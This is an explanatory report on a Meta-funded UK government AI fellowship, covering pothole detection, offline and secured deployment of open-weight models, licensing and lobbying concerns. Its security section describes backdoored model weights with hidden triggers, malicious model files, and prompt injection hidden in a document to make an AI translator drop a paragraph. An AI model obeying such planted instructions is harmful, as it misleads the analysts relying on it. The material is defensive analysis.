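The ownership claim originally comes from Kaplan's post of July 2025, in which he wrote that "anything built through the program using open source models is government-owned". DSIT did not mention ownership in July or in January. Kaplan's company, Meta, funds the scheme but would not normally decide who owns software written inside a British department. He may well have been describing an agreement between the partners, in which case the agreement itself would be much better evidence than his summary.

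The secondments complicate the question of who owns the code. Under British law, the copyright in work that employees do as part of their job normally belongs to their employer. King's College London still employs Luo during the fellowship, so it might have a claim to the code he writes at DSIT unless his secondment agreement transfers the rights to the government. Such agreements usually cover this, and this one probably does too. But the transfer has to be in writing, because the government doesn't acquire the rights just by hosting a fellow.

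If a fellow builds on Llama, the government could own the program and any changes the fellow made to the model, but Meta would still own the original model and set its licence terms. Kaplan's phrase "anything built" can therefore cover only what the fellows add.

Kaplan also concluded that because the government owns the tools, its sensitive data can stay inside government. CMS makes the same connection, but it is weak, because where the data go depends on where the program and its model run, whoever owns them. Ownership does give the government the right to choose a licence. DSIT promised to release the fellows' work for anyone to use, and only the owner of the code, or someone with the owner's permission, can do that. After an open release, ownership would matter much less, since a council could copy and alter the tool whoever owned it.

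### A different approach for job seekers

On the day it named the fellows, DSIT also announced an assistant for job seekers. The government selected Anthropic for this project, which uses the company's own engineers and its closed model, Claude, whereas the fellowship borrows researchers and gives them open models. Anthropic describes the assistant as "agentic", meaning that it guides a person through a process step by step as well as answering questions. It is meant to offer career advice, help users find training, direct them to the right service and remember earlier conversations so that they don't have to start again on each visit. Users can control what it remembers and can opt out, and DSIT has said that the service will be entirely optional.

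Anthropic's engineers work alongside civil servants at the Government Digital Service so that the government can eventually maintain the system independently. This would give officials some of the control that Kaplan promised from open models, though only over the software around Claude, not Claude itself. In January 2026 DSIT expected a pilot to begin later that year. The assistant is separate from the GOV.UK Chat chatbot, which PublicTechnology reports was first built on OpenAI's technology and now runs on Claude. The government has therefore already replaced one closed supplier with another while keeping the service. A department can do this as long as another company offers a suitable model at a price it can afford.

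## How image analysis can help councils rank transport repairs

The UK government described the fellows' project on infrastructure repairs in only one sentence in January 2026, and King's College London repeated it a week later without describing a design. Neither named a partner council, a type of camera or a method of ranking. "Infrastructure" could mean bridges, signs and street lights as well as roads, but roads are the most likely subject. British councils already use cameras and AI to inspect roads, and how well those systems have worked is the best available guide to what the fellows could achieve.

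### From a camera to a repair crew

Suppose a council van drives past a pothole. A typical system gets from the video to a repair in six steps:

1. A phone, dashboard camera or specialised survey vehicle films the road while a satellite receiver logs its position.
2. A computer vision model picks out potholes and cracks in each frame. It has learned from photographs in which people marked the damage by hand. Some models draw a box around each defect, and others trace its outline, which gives a better estimate of its area.
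3. Software grades the defect by its type and size.
4. Software works out where the defect lies on the council's map.
5. Software merges repeat sightings, because the same pothole appears in several frames and again on the next drive.
6. The council ranks the defects by danger, traffic and cost of repair, and sends a crew to those at the top.

Potholes are hard to grade from ordinary photographs, which don't record depth, and a puddle hides it altogether. According to the Asphalt Industry Alliance's *ALARM Survey 2026*, an annual survey of councils by a trade body for asphalt suppliers, 73% of those that responded use a guideline depth of 40 mm to define a pothole. Lasers can measure depth, but they cost far more than a dashboard camera. When merging records, the software may also list one pothole twice or treat two neighbouring potholes as one if the satellite position is a few metres out.

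### Why most alarms can be false

Serious defects are rare, so even a good detector can produce more false alarms than real finds. In an invented example, a van collects 10,000 images, 200 of which (2%) show a serious defect. The model finds 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 9,800. It therefore flags 180 images correctly and 490 wrongly, and misses 20 with defects. The model classifies about 95% of all the images correctly, but only 27% of the 670 it flags show a serious defect.

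The effect on inspectors' time depends on how they check the flags. At a minute per image, checking 670 flags on a screen takes about 11 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 10,000 images. If an inspector instead drives to every flagged spot and spends 20 minutes on each, the work takes 223 hours, including 163 hours on false alarms. Inspectors should therefore check the flags on screen first. This won't find the 20 missed defects, because inspectors see only the images that the model flagged.

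Driving the route twice can help. If the errors on the two drives were independent, and the system flagged a spot only when both drives agreed, it would find 162 of the 200 defects and raise about 25 false alarms. If one sighting were enough, it would find 198 but raise over 950 false alarms. The actual improvement will be smaller because the errors are not independent. For example, a dark patch of tar may look like a pothole on both drives.

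### Tests on British roads

The most detailed British evidence concerns grading road condition. *PAS 2161* (Muller, Brittain and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research company TRL ran for the Department for Transport in spring 2025. Sixteen suppliers entered 25 technologies, which surveyed about 300 km of road in Cumberland, Essex and Liverpool and graded every ten-metre section from 1 (no deterioration) to 5 (severe). TRL had 19 council engineers driven round the routes, seven to nine on each, and used their most common grade as the benchmark.

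To pass, a technology had to match the engineers' grade on at least 60% of 100-metre lengths and come within one grade on at least 90%. It also had to agree with a group of the other technologies and give reasonably stable results on repeat drives. Most suppliers recalibrated and submitted a second set of results, so TRL assessed 49 submissions. Only 20 reached the 60% mark. Nine technologies won approval, though Highways' *DfT approves PAS 2161 compliant survey systems* reported ten in the first official list.

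The engineers did not agree perfectly with each other, so a pass mark of 60% is less lenient than it looks. TRL discarded 5 of their 24 sets of ratings because they were outliers or matched the others too poorly.

The larger weakness is that the trial included very few roads in poor condition. The engineers put 99% of the benchmark in grades 1 to 3, so a device that reported grade 2 everywhere would have come within one grade on 99% of lengths. That device would have failed the exact-match test. But a system could still have passed if it graded the three common categories correctly 70% of the time and never recognised the two worst. Approval is therefore good evidence that a technology can describe a whole network, but weak evidence that it can find the worst roads.

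It is weaker still for single potholes. TRL combined the ten-metre grades into 100-metre lengths to reduce the effect of location errors. In an example in TRL's *PAS2161 FAQs*, one ten-metre section has the worst possible grade, but the 100-metre length containing it is graded 2. TRL looked for routes with more bad road for its 2026 trial. Suppliers had until 6 November to submit their results.

Five of the ten portable devices, typically phones or dashboard cameras, are on the approved list, compared with two of the ten dedicated survey vehicles. These numbers are too small to show that cheap cameras work better, but they do show that a tool can be approved without a specialised vehicle.

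Councils have begun using such systems for safety inspections, which aim to find individual defects. Stoke-on-Trent City Council tried one for a year on its entire 574-mile network and said in *Cutting edge AI technology driving improvements on Stoke-on-Trent’s roads* (2025) that it helped identify defects more efficiently. Ames (2025) reported in *Surrey gets ahead of the pothole game with switch to AI* that Surrey was thought to be the first UK council to log and programme pothole repairs solely with video and AI.

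West Sussex is more cautious. It is fitting cameras to eight inspection vehicles for a multi-year trial, and inspectors will review what the AI finds. According to West Sussex County Council's *New AI technology trial aims to make West Sussex road inspections safer*, the trial's measures will include miles inspected per shift, repeat visits and speed of reporting. These would show whether the cameras save time. To learn how many defects the cameras miss, the council would also have to send inspectors along stretches where the AI found nothing.

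### Roads the model has not seen before

A detector that works in one place may do badly in another. In Hertfordshire, the company Robotiz3d raised its system's accuracy at identifying potholes from 66% to 100% after scanning roads around the county, according to the Local Government Association's *Hertfordshire County Council*. The 66% figure is probably the better guide to how the system would first perform in another county. The 100% figure is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms, because a system could find every pothole and still wrongly flag many shadows.

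Researchers have found bigger drops. *Self-Supervised Visual Prompting for Cross-Domain Road Damage Detection* (2025) tested two methods for adapting a detector to new roads. The researchers trained detectors on images from Japan, India or the Czech Republic. They scored them by mean average precision, which rises towards 100 as a detector finds more of the damage with fewer false alarms. The better method scored 88 to 90 on images from the other two countries. It scored only 37 to 38 on a separate collection called CNRDD, and about 50 on a third collection from a 2022 competition.

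Some of that drop may come from the labels. If one team marked hairline cracks as damage and another ignored them, a detector trained on the first team's labels would lose points for finding real cracks in the second team's images. *RDD4D* (2025) criticises researchers for often comparing results on their own datasets and covering only a handful of damage types, which makes published scores a poor basis for choosing a tool.

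Cameras and weather matter as well. The largest public collection, RDD2022, has 47,420 images from six countries, none of them the UK. According to *StripRFNet* (2025), its Chinese images include sets taken from drones and motorbikes, which photograph the road from quite different heights than a van does. Rain adds reflections and fills potholes with water. A fellow who started from public data would therefore need British images from several counties, taken in both winter and summer, and people to label them. The model should then be tested on counties left out of its training data. TRL found in an earlier trial in Surrey that some technologies had overfitted, meaning they did well on the benchmark data but poorly on other roads.

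### What ranking needs besides images

Image analysis can produce a list of defects, but deciding which to repair first requires information that no photograph of the road contains. TRL told the engineers in its trial to leave priority out of their grades by ignoring a road's strategic importance, location and traffic, so a worn main road and an equally worn country lane would get the same grade.

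Here is an invented case of two potholes, with made-up risks:

| | Quiet lane | Main road |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 60 mm | 45 mm |
| Vehicles a day | 100 | 5,000 |
| Chance of damage to each vehicle | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Expected damage | 0.1 vehicles a day | 1 vehicle a day |
| Repair cost, including traffic control | £60 | £300 |
| Damage prevented per £100 | 0.17 vehicles a day | 0.33 vehicles a day |

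The main road should come first, because each pound spent there prevents twice as much damage, but a system that ranked by depth would send the crew to the lane. Images of the potholes could provide only their depth. The council would have to supply the traffic counts and costs from its own records, and somebody would have to estimate the risks. The council might also want to give extra weight to cyclists, who can be badly hurt by a hole that would only damage a car's tyre, but more training images will not settle that value judgement.

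The official road ratings used to mix condition with importance. The Department for Transport's *Road conditions in England to March 2025* (2026) explains that an A road rated red could be in the same condition as a B road rated amber, because the thresholds were stricter for busier roads. This was a crude but sensible way to rank roads, since local A roads make up about 10% of the council network and carry about 31% of all traffic. The new 1 to 5 grades describe condition alone, which makes them easier to compare but leaves more of the ranking to councils.

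Repairing the worst road first can also waste money. A council may do better to seal a road with small cracks before water gets in than to spend the same sum rebuilding a short stretch that has already failed. The Department for Transport reports that preservation, which includes surface dressing, is the most common type of treatment. To compare the two options, a council needs to know how fast each road will decay, which depends partly on layers below the surface that a camera cannot record.

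### Finding defects or paying for repairs

Councils in England and Wales must maintain their highways under section 41 of the Highways Act 1980. If a pothole injures someone, the council can defend itself under section 58 by showing that it took reasonable care, and a court will consider what it knew or should have known about the danger. Camera records can therefore help a council by showing that it had recently inspected the road, or hurt it by showing that the system flagged the pothole and nobody acted. The Asphalt Industry Alliance puts the cost of road users' claims in 2025/26 at £31.0 million, nearly half of it for staff time.

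The Department for Transport's figures to March 2025 show that councils should have considered maintenance on 5% of their A roads, 7% of their B and C roads and 17% of unclassified roads, which are mostly minor and residential. The alliance's survey, published in March 2026, estimates that clearing the repair backlog in England and Wales would cost £18.62 billion and take 12 years. Councils reported that their road budgets for the year were £1.37 billion short of what they needed to meet their own targets. Asphalt suppliers and councils would both gain from higher spending, so these estimates may be too high, but the gap would still be large if the true figures were half as big.

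Better detection can cover only a small part of the year's shortfall. Councils filled 1.9 million potholes in the year, at an average of £78.45 each. A planned repair costs £63.11, and an unplanned one costs £93.79. If better information had let councils plan all these repairs, they would have saved about £29 million, or 2% of the shortfall. The alliance estimates a larger benefit, £203 million a year, from reducing all unplanned road maintenance to the level that councils consider appropriate. That would free money for planned work, but bad weather and old roads, which better detection can't change, cause much of the unplanned work.

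Money is therefore the tighter limit for most councils. One council official said in the survey that the new monitoring standard would help authorities understand their networks but "won't increase the level of funding". The fellows' project can still help, because a council that can afford only a tenth of its repairs gains a good deal from choosing the right ones.

Unclassified roads make up about 62% of the council network in England, and the government expects councils to survey 90% of them only once in four years. Some of the data will be out of date before anyone uses it, so more frequent images could reveal problems that councils do not know about.

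### What a free tool would add

Councils can already buy this technology fairly cheaply. Cambridgeshire is paying Route Reports £102,916 for 26 months of an AI inspection service, with officers reviewing the footage, according to Highways' *Cambridgeshire deploys AI inspections regime*. That is about £47,500 a year, or the average cost of filling about 600 potholes. The county's repair backlog is £800 million. If all 154 highway authorities in England paid the same and a free tool replaced every contract, they would save about £7 million a year, before paying for their own cameras, computers and technical support, which Cambridgeshire's fee may partly cover.

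Regulation limits what a free tool could replace. The Department for Transport's *Road condition monitoring standard* (2025) requires councils to use an approved survey for the data they report to government on A, B and C roads, although they may finish existing contracts first. Approval lasts only while a supplier keeps the methods it used in the trial. Retraining an open model on a council's own roads, as Robotiz3d did in Hertfordshire, might improve the results but end the approval. The rule does not cover unclassified roads or safety inspections, so a free tool would be easier to introduce there.

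It could also use cameras that councils already own. Bin lorries regularly visit the residential streets that road surveys reach least often. *Cambridge launches AI Accelerator to help local government deploy AI* (ai@cam, 2026) describes six projects that each receive up to £25,000. In one, University of Cambridge researchers are using cameras already fitted to bin lorries to detect dumped rubbish, and a person checks each report before anyone acts. A pothole detector could run on similar footage if the cameras have a clear enough view of the road surface.

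The fellows may contribute more by sharing a labelled collection of British road images than by building another detector. With some counties kept back for testing, councils could compare how well suppliers' systems perform on single potholes and badly damaged roads, where TRL's trial provides the least evidence. Suppliers have little reason to publish such a collection themselves.

Open ranking software would also be useful. Approved suppliers must deliver their grades in a common file format, so one program could accept data from any of them and combine it with a council's traffic counts, accident records and repair costs. Residents could see how much weight their council gives to a bus route or a school, and councillors could change the weights without buying a new camera system.

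## How AI tools run offline or on secured networks

Defence and national security teams handle secrets, so the UK government wants the fellows' tools for them to run "offline or within secured networks". A council can use a rented server to analyse photographs of potholes, which are not secret. The government's phrase covers several arrangements. A paramedic's laptop with no signal is offline. A server in a defence building may be on an isolated network with no internet connection. A secured network can also be a protected part of a commercial cloud, where a company such as Microsoft still runs the computers. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, described Amazon and Microsoft hosting Llama in secure clouds and IBM bringing it to agencies' self-managed data centres.

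DSIT has described no design for the fellows' tools, but an open-weight model would work in all three arrangements.

### Getting a model onto an isolated network

The work begins on a computer with an internet connection. A model's weights file can also contain program code, and in some formats that code runs as soon as an engineer loads the model. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), co-signed by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), therefore recommends formats that cannot execute code. It also recommends trusted suppliers, and cites 2025 research in which malicious model files got past the checks of popular sharing sites.

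The engineer then checks that the file is the one the developer published. A program calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one of the file's billions of numbers changes, and the engineer compares this with the developer's hash. This detects changes made in transit, but not problems already in the published file. A compressed version made by a volunteer has a different hash from the original, so the engineer can't check it against the original's hash. A defence team would do better to make its own compressed version from the original or use the developer's.

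Next, engineers quarantine the model on a separate machine, scan it and test its answers. If it passes, they add that exact version to a register of approved models and transfer it to the secured network, on a scanned drive or over a link that lets data travel only inwards. They also have to transfer the supporting software. The installation commands in *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's instructions for an open-weight model it released in August 2026, fetch programs from the internet, so they would fail on an isolated network. The model's files also won't load in versions of llama.cpp, the program that runs them, from before that month, so an engineer who brought an older version would have to go back for a newer one and put it through the same checks.

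Staff reach the model through a web page on the internal network. The tool can search the department's own documents and draft answers from what it finds, as Caddy does with public guidance. The search program should check each user's clearance before it passes any text to the model. If the model received every document with an instruction to withhold some, a cleverly worded question might still reveal their contents.

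The system also needs a log. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs. On a secret network, such a log is as sensitive as the documents copied into it.

Updates are slow, because every new version has to go through the whole process again.

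### How much memory a model needs

To answer quickly, a computer has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory, usually on graphics processors (GPUs). Developers commonly publish each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB. Storing each weight in four bits instead reduces this to 35 GB.

| Parameters | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
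|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB |

A data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold the compressed 70-billion-parameter model, while the original needs at least two. Real files are somewhat bigger than the table suggests because they also store the information needed to decompress the weights. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) lists a popular four-bit version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama that is 69% smaller than the original, rather than 75% smaller. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 43 GB.

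The computer also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and compressing the model's weights does not reduce this. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) ran models fully offline on hospital records of up to about 27,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Their 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to four bits per weight, used 38.6 GB of memory on the least demanding question and 53.6 GB on the most demanding. If ten analysts loaded long documents at once, the documents might need more memory than the model itself, so a small installation would have to make some analysts wait.

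Retraining all of a model's weights takes more hardware than running it. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends one 80 GB GPU to run the uncompressed 30-billion-parameter model or adjust it lightly, and eight to retrain it fully. A department that wanted to train the model further on classified text would need the GPUs inside the secured network.

### What compression costs in accuracy

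Engineers call this kind of compression quantisation. In the simplest version, which Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, set out, a program finds the largest weight in a group, ignoring minus signs, and calculates a step size:

step = largest weight ÷ (2^(bits − 1) − 1)

It then rounds every weight to the nearest whole number of steps. If the largest weight is 0.7, with four bits the step is 0.7 ÷ 7, or 0.1, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. With eight bits, the step is 0.7 ÷ 127, and the same weight becomes about 0.342. Rounding introduces small errors across the model's billions of weights.

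Saukkoriipi and colleagues measured the effect with 1,664 questions about 183 patients who were undergoing breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. These are some of their results, with the peak memory each model used:

| Model | Accuracy at 16 bits | Accuracy at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 95.3% (148.2 GB) | 92.1% (53.6 GB) |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 94.9% (148.2 GB) | 84.6% (53.6 GB) |
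| Qwen3, 30 billion | 95.1% (61.8 GB) | 94.1% (20.5 GB) |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 92.7% (71.9 GB) | 92.5% (36.0 GB) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 91.1% (15.0 GB) | 85.3% (10.0 GB) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 79.9% (22.7 GB) | 72.6% (13.0 GB) |

Llama 3.1's three-point fall means about 131 wrong answers instead of 78. Llama 3.3 made three times as many mistakes after the same compression. The two mid-sized models lost a point or less, so a department short of memory may do better with a smaller model that compresses well than with the largest one it can fit. Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, which could rule it out for British defence work, but Google's Gemma did nearly as well.

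More bits did not always improve accuracy. At eight bits, Llama 3.1's accuracy dropped to 65.1%, far below its four-bit score. That is unusual, since *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that several eight-bit methods stayed within 2.5% of the original in most cases. The eight-bit method probably suited those Llama models badly. Tests of the original model would not have revealed the drop, so a department should test the compressed file it will run.

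Newer models may lose less performance when compressed. Meta reports that four-bit versions of Muse Glimmer lose 0.2% or 1.0% on average across 15 benchmarks, depending on file size. An average can still hide a large loss on one task, as it does in translation.

### Translating a sensitive document

The Alan Turing Institute's 2025 call for fellows included translation for national security among its examples. If an ally sent a 30-page report in Polish and it arrived on the isolated network as a scan, a text-recognition program would first turn the images into text. If the program misread a digit, every later step would repeat the mistake.

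The tool splits the report into passages and gives each one to the model with a glossary, so that a military unit has the same English name throughout. Engineers should turn off the random variation that makes chatbots less repetitive. Marie and Fujita found that setting it high lowered a small Llama model's score on a standard translation measure by 1.3 to 1.6 points for Japanese and French, at least as much as four-bit compression usually did.

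Compression reduces translation quality more for some languages than for others. With one common four-bit method, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 lost 0.9 points translating Polish into English and 6.2 points translating Zulu. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 0.3 points on French and 9.7 on Malayalam, a language of southern India. Other four-bit methods did less damage, but losses were generally largest for languages that the model already translated poorly. This is a problem for intelligence work, where a department may most want machine translation for languages that few of its staff can read. Llama 3.3 officially supports eight languages, which do not include Russian, Arabic or Chinese.

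Real documents may be harder than the test, because its foreign texts were translated from English, and translations tend to use simpler and more regular language than native writers do.

Once the model has finished, the tool places the draft beside the original. An ordinary program without AI can check that dates and quantities match. Then a linguist who knows Polish must read both versions, because a mistranslation can be fluent. If the model drops the "not" from "the convoy will not leave before Friday", an analyst who reads only the English has no reason to doubt it. The linguist corrects and approves the draft, and the log records her changes with the model's version number. Over time, the corrections would show which languages and subjects the tool handles badly.

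A department with thousands of documents and few linguists will be tempted to use the rough translations to choose which documents a linguist reads. The worst translation errors may then be in the documents that weren't chosen. Having a linguist read a random sample of those would at least show how often this happens.

### When the network fails

The 2025 call also suggested AI tools that work offline to help emergency crews and NHS staff. A crew can't carry a server, so the model has to fit on a laptop or phone.

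Muse Glimmer's smaller version needs about 17 GB of memory for text, which a powerful laptop can hold. Meta measured about 38 tokens a second on a high-end MacBook with an extra program that speeds up the output. That is faster than most people read, but the model first writes out its reasoning, a step users can shorten but not switch off. If it wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning, a paramedic would wait about 53 seconds for the answer to begin.

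Phones need much smaller models. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed for Meta with about a billion parameters, which takes up roughly half a gigabyte at four bits per parameter. *Optimizing LLMs Using Quantization for Mobile Execution* (2025) warns that compressing models below four bits usually damages them too much for general use, though it can still work where a model has only a limited set of possible outputs. Such compression might suit an app that sorts a crew's notes under six headings.

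In the Finnish results, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which fits easily on a good laptop, got about one question in seven wrong when stored at four bits per parameter. That error rate is a reason for caution in medical uses. The Turing Institute's 3-billion-parameter model matched much larger ones on a single health task, which suggests that narrow training can make up some of the difference.

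For most emergencies, a safer design would use the model only to find the right page in the ambulance service's official treatment guidelines, which the device could store. The crew would then read the original wording instead of a paraphrase. They would easily notice an irrelevant page, but might not notice a believable wrong dose in a paraphrase.

A local model cannot supply live information. During a network failure, the crew loses access to the patient's latest test results and the list of hospitals with free beds. A laptop can show only what it copied before the connection dropped, so copying data often and clearly showing when it was copied may help more than a better model.

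### What running locally does not prevent

Running a model locally keeps documents in the building and stops a supplier from withdrawing the service. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the company cannot see what users enter into a downloaded Llama model or what it produces.

Running a model locally does not make its answers correct. Saukkoriipi and colleagues had clinicians review the mistakes of their best model, which ran uncompressed inside the hospital's network, and found that 2.9% of its answers contained clinically significant errors. In a few cases, the model answered a question correctly but made a dangerous mistake when the same question was worded differently.

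Tampered weights are harder to find than bad code. Someone who alters a model during training can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. Until the trigger appears, the model passes ordinary tests. An isolated network would stop such a model from sending secrets to an outsider, but the model could still mistranslate any report that mentions a certain ship. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests comparing the outputs of several models. For an important report, a department could run a second model from another developer and have a linguist check where the two translations disagree. This would also catch many ordinary mistakes, but it needs extra memory or time.

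Documents can carry an attack too, known as prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A foreign service that expected Britain to intercept a report could hide a line in it telling any AI translator to leave out the third paragraph. David C thinks it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection, and he warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the instruction. In Meta's own test, 28.4% of such attacks succeeded against Muse Glimmer.

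He advises limiting the harm with ordinary software. A translation tool does not need to send messages, delete files or open other documents, so engineers should not give it the means to do so. A hidden instruction can then do no more than spoil one translation. The linguist, who has the original in front of her, should notice that a paragraph is missing.

A local model's knowledge also goes out of date. Muse Glimmer's knowledge ends on 4 January 2026, so without newer documents the model would probably still describe DSIT as a working department. Adding recent documents to the search fixes this for the subjects they cover. On other subjects, the model may give an outdated answer with no sign that it is outdated.

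### What the fellows could publish

The UK government promised in July 2025 to open-source the fellows' work, and it could release much of a translation tool. The code that splits documents, checks numbers and displays the original and the translation contains no secrets. The fellows could also publish their evaluation methods, with invented reports in place of real ones. A hospital could then adapt the tool for patients' letters. Outsiders could confirm that the tool works on the invented reports, but they would have to rely on the government's account of how it performs on real ones.

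The real documents must stay secret, and so must any model trained on them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes attacks that recover training data from a finished model, or reveal whether that data included a particular record. A Llama model tuned on intelligence reports would therefore be about as sensitive as the reports. Keeping the documents in a searchable store and leaving the model unchanged avoids much of this problem. It also lets the department delete a document or hide it from some users, which is very hard once a model has been trained on it.

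Configurations can also expose sensitive information, though less obviously. A glossary can reveal which military units an agency is watching, and access rules can show how its teams are organised. Knowing which model a tool uses also helps an attacker. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine a prompt injection through failed attempts, which a well-monitored system can detect. But if the tool's code is public and attackers know which open-weight model it uses, they can practise on their own copy without being detected. The fellows can reduce this risk by keeping the model's name and exact instructions private, but they should design the tool on the assumption that both will leak.

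Open publication can still be a good idea. Other engineers may find flaws in public code before an attacker uses them, and publishing a tool that can't do harm carries little risk. For the defence projects, however, "open-sourced" can only mean that the government publishes the general-purpose parts.

### Whether Llama's licence allows defence work

The public terms for Llama appear to forbid much of this work. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people use, change and share the model for free, but anyone who distributes a product containing Llama must display "Built with Llama", and companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission. Users must also follow an acceptable use policy. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans activities that risk death or bodily harm, including "military, warfare, nuclear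 industries or applications, espionage". An intelligence agency would struggle to argue that its work is unrelated to espionage, though a lawyer could argue that translating a report endangers nobody.

In November 2024, Clegg announced that Meta would make an exception and let American agencies and their contractors use Llama for defence and national security. NDTV reported that the offer extended to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, confirmed this the following September and added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions. He encouraged governments to tune Llama on their own secret data.

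British defence teams can therefore use Llama under Meta's exception, but not under the public licence alone. The policy for Llama 4, which Meta released months after making the exception, still contains the ban. Neither Clegg nor Kaplan said how long the exception lasts or what conditions apply, and Kaplan wrote that Meta would consider adding countries "in consultation with the US government". If Meta withdrew the exception, the downloaded model would keep working, but a defence team that kept using it could breach the licence. The Llama 3.2 terms let Meta end the licence for a breach, after which the user must delete the model. Meta seems unlikely to sue the Ministry of Defence over this, but a country that wants sovereign capability would not choose to depend on permission that a foreign company can withdraw.

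The exception also doesn't cover everyone who copies the fellows' code. Switzerland is not on Meta's list, so the Swiss army could download a British tool built on Llama but would need its own permission from Meta to run the model. Meta invites government agencies to apply for permission case by case if their intended use is prohibited.

The same policy could also affect the fellows' transport work, because it bans the "operation of critical infrastructure". Meta counts highways and bridges as critical infrastructure and gives running an electricity grid as an example of a banned use. Ranking potholes for repair is very different from running a grid, and a specialised image detector would not need Llama. A fellow who did want to use Llama for this work would be sensible to ask Meta first.

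Muse Glimmer avoids these difficulties. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that has no military-use ban or list of approved countries. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, head of the industry group OpenUK, calling the new terms "markedly different from Llama". She adds that the model is still not fully open source, because Meta withheld the training data and code. The model came out more than six months into the fellowship, so a fellow who had already built a tool on Llama would have to weigh the simpler licence against retesting everything.

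## Objections to Meta's funding and what the government later did

DSIT named the fellows on 27 January 2026, about a week after the government said it would consult on banning children under 16 from social media. Facebook and Instagram would lose young users under such a ban, and their owner, Meta, was paying for specialists to work in the department that was drawing up the policy. Booth's Guardian article that day included objections from three critics.

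Foxglove, a campaign group that takes technology companies to court, raised concerns about lobbying. Daisy Greenwell, co-founder of the parents' movement Smartphone Free Childhood, was concerned about Meta's access to government while ministers were making policy on children's safety. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who has long campaigned for children's rights online, objected to dependence on Silicon Valley. The Guardian also reported that Meta executives had met ministers 50 times in two years.

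Foxglove's opposition to the grant was predictable, since it lists a case against Meta among its work and has hosted a webinar on legal fights against the company. But its objection does not depend on its motives, and the other two critics were concerned about different harms. Meta might gain softer regulation, more users for its AI models or more time with officials, and each would require different evidence.

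### The grant and the first talk of a ban

Meta replied that it had allocated the money before anyone suggested a social media ban. The dates mostly support this, and Meta cannot have offered the grant in response to a consultation that did not yet exist. MLex's *Meta funds AI engineer program to help UK government build public-service tools* (2025) is dated 11 July 2025. Bloomberg's *UK Weighs Australia-Style Social Media Ban for Children* (2026) reports that six months later, on 15 January 2026, the health secretary, Wes Streeting, said that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, was encouraging debate about a ban.

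"Floated" is too strong, though. SiliconANGLE's *UK mulls social media ban for kids under 16* (2026) reports that ministers first opposed a ban, then softened under pressure from campaigners and their own MPs, 61 of whom had written to Starmer. Somebody must already have proposed a ban for ministers to oppose it. Peter Kyle, who launched the fellowship as technology secretary, had said in November 2024 that a ban was on the table, though he wanted more evidence first.

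Meta's reply also answered a narrower charge than the one critics were making. In July 2025 the Online Safety Act already governed Meta's platforms, and ministers were deciding whether AI companies could train their models on copyrighted work. Meta therefore had reason to want the government's goodwill whether or not it faced a particular ban.

### What happened to the ban

The best proof that the grant led to favourable regulation for Meta would be a letter or minute in which someone raised the grant while discussing a rule. Weaker evidence would be a rule that treated Instagram more leniently than TikTok, or a late rule change that Meta had wanted and its rivals had not.

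On 15 April 2026 Labour MPs again rejected a ban and instead gave ministers powers to impose restrictions after the consultation, which for a few weeks could have lent some support to suspicions about Meta's funding. The next day Starmer met executives from Meta, TikTok, Google and X and pressed them to do more for children's safety, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Act on child safety, UK's Starmer tells social-media execs*. By the end of the month the government had committed to some form of restriction for under-16s, according to Morningstar's *UK government vows restrictions on social media for under-16s*.

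On 15 June ministers announced the ban. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) lists Instagram and Facebook among the platforms the ban would cover, along with Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. The consultation had received more than 116,000 responses, and ministers reported that nine in ten parents supported a ban.

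In December, the government announced that platforms will have to keep under-16s off from 26 May 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026). It expects the rules to cover a third Meta service, Threads. Ofcom, the communications regulator, will publish the final list of platforms covered in May. It will be able to fine a company that fails to enforce the rules up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Self's *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (2026). The £18 million figure is about 25 times the value of Meta's grant.

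So the grant did not get Meta an exemption. The government's plan to leave out WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, is weak evidence of favouritism because the plan leaves out messaging apps in general, including Signal, which Meta does not own.

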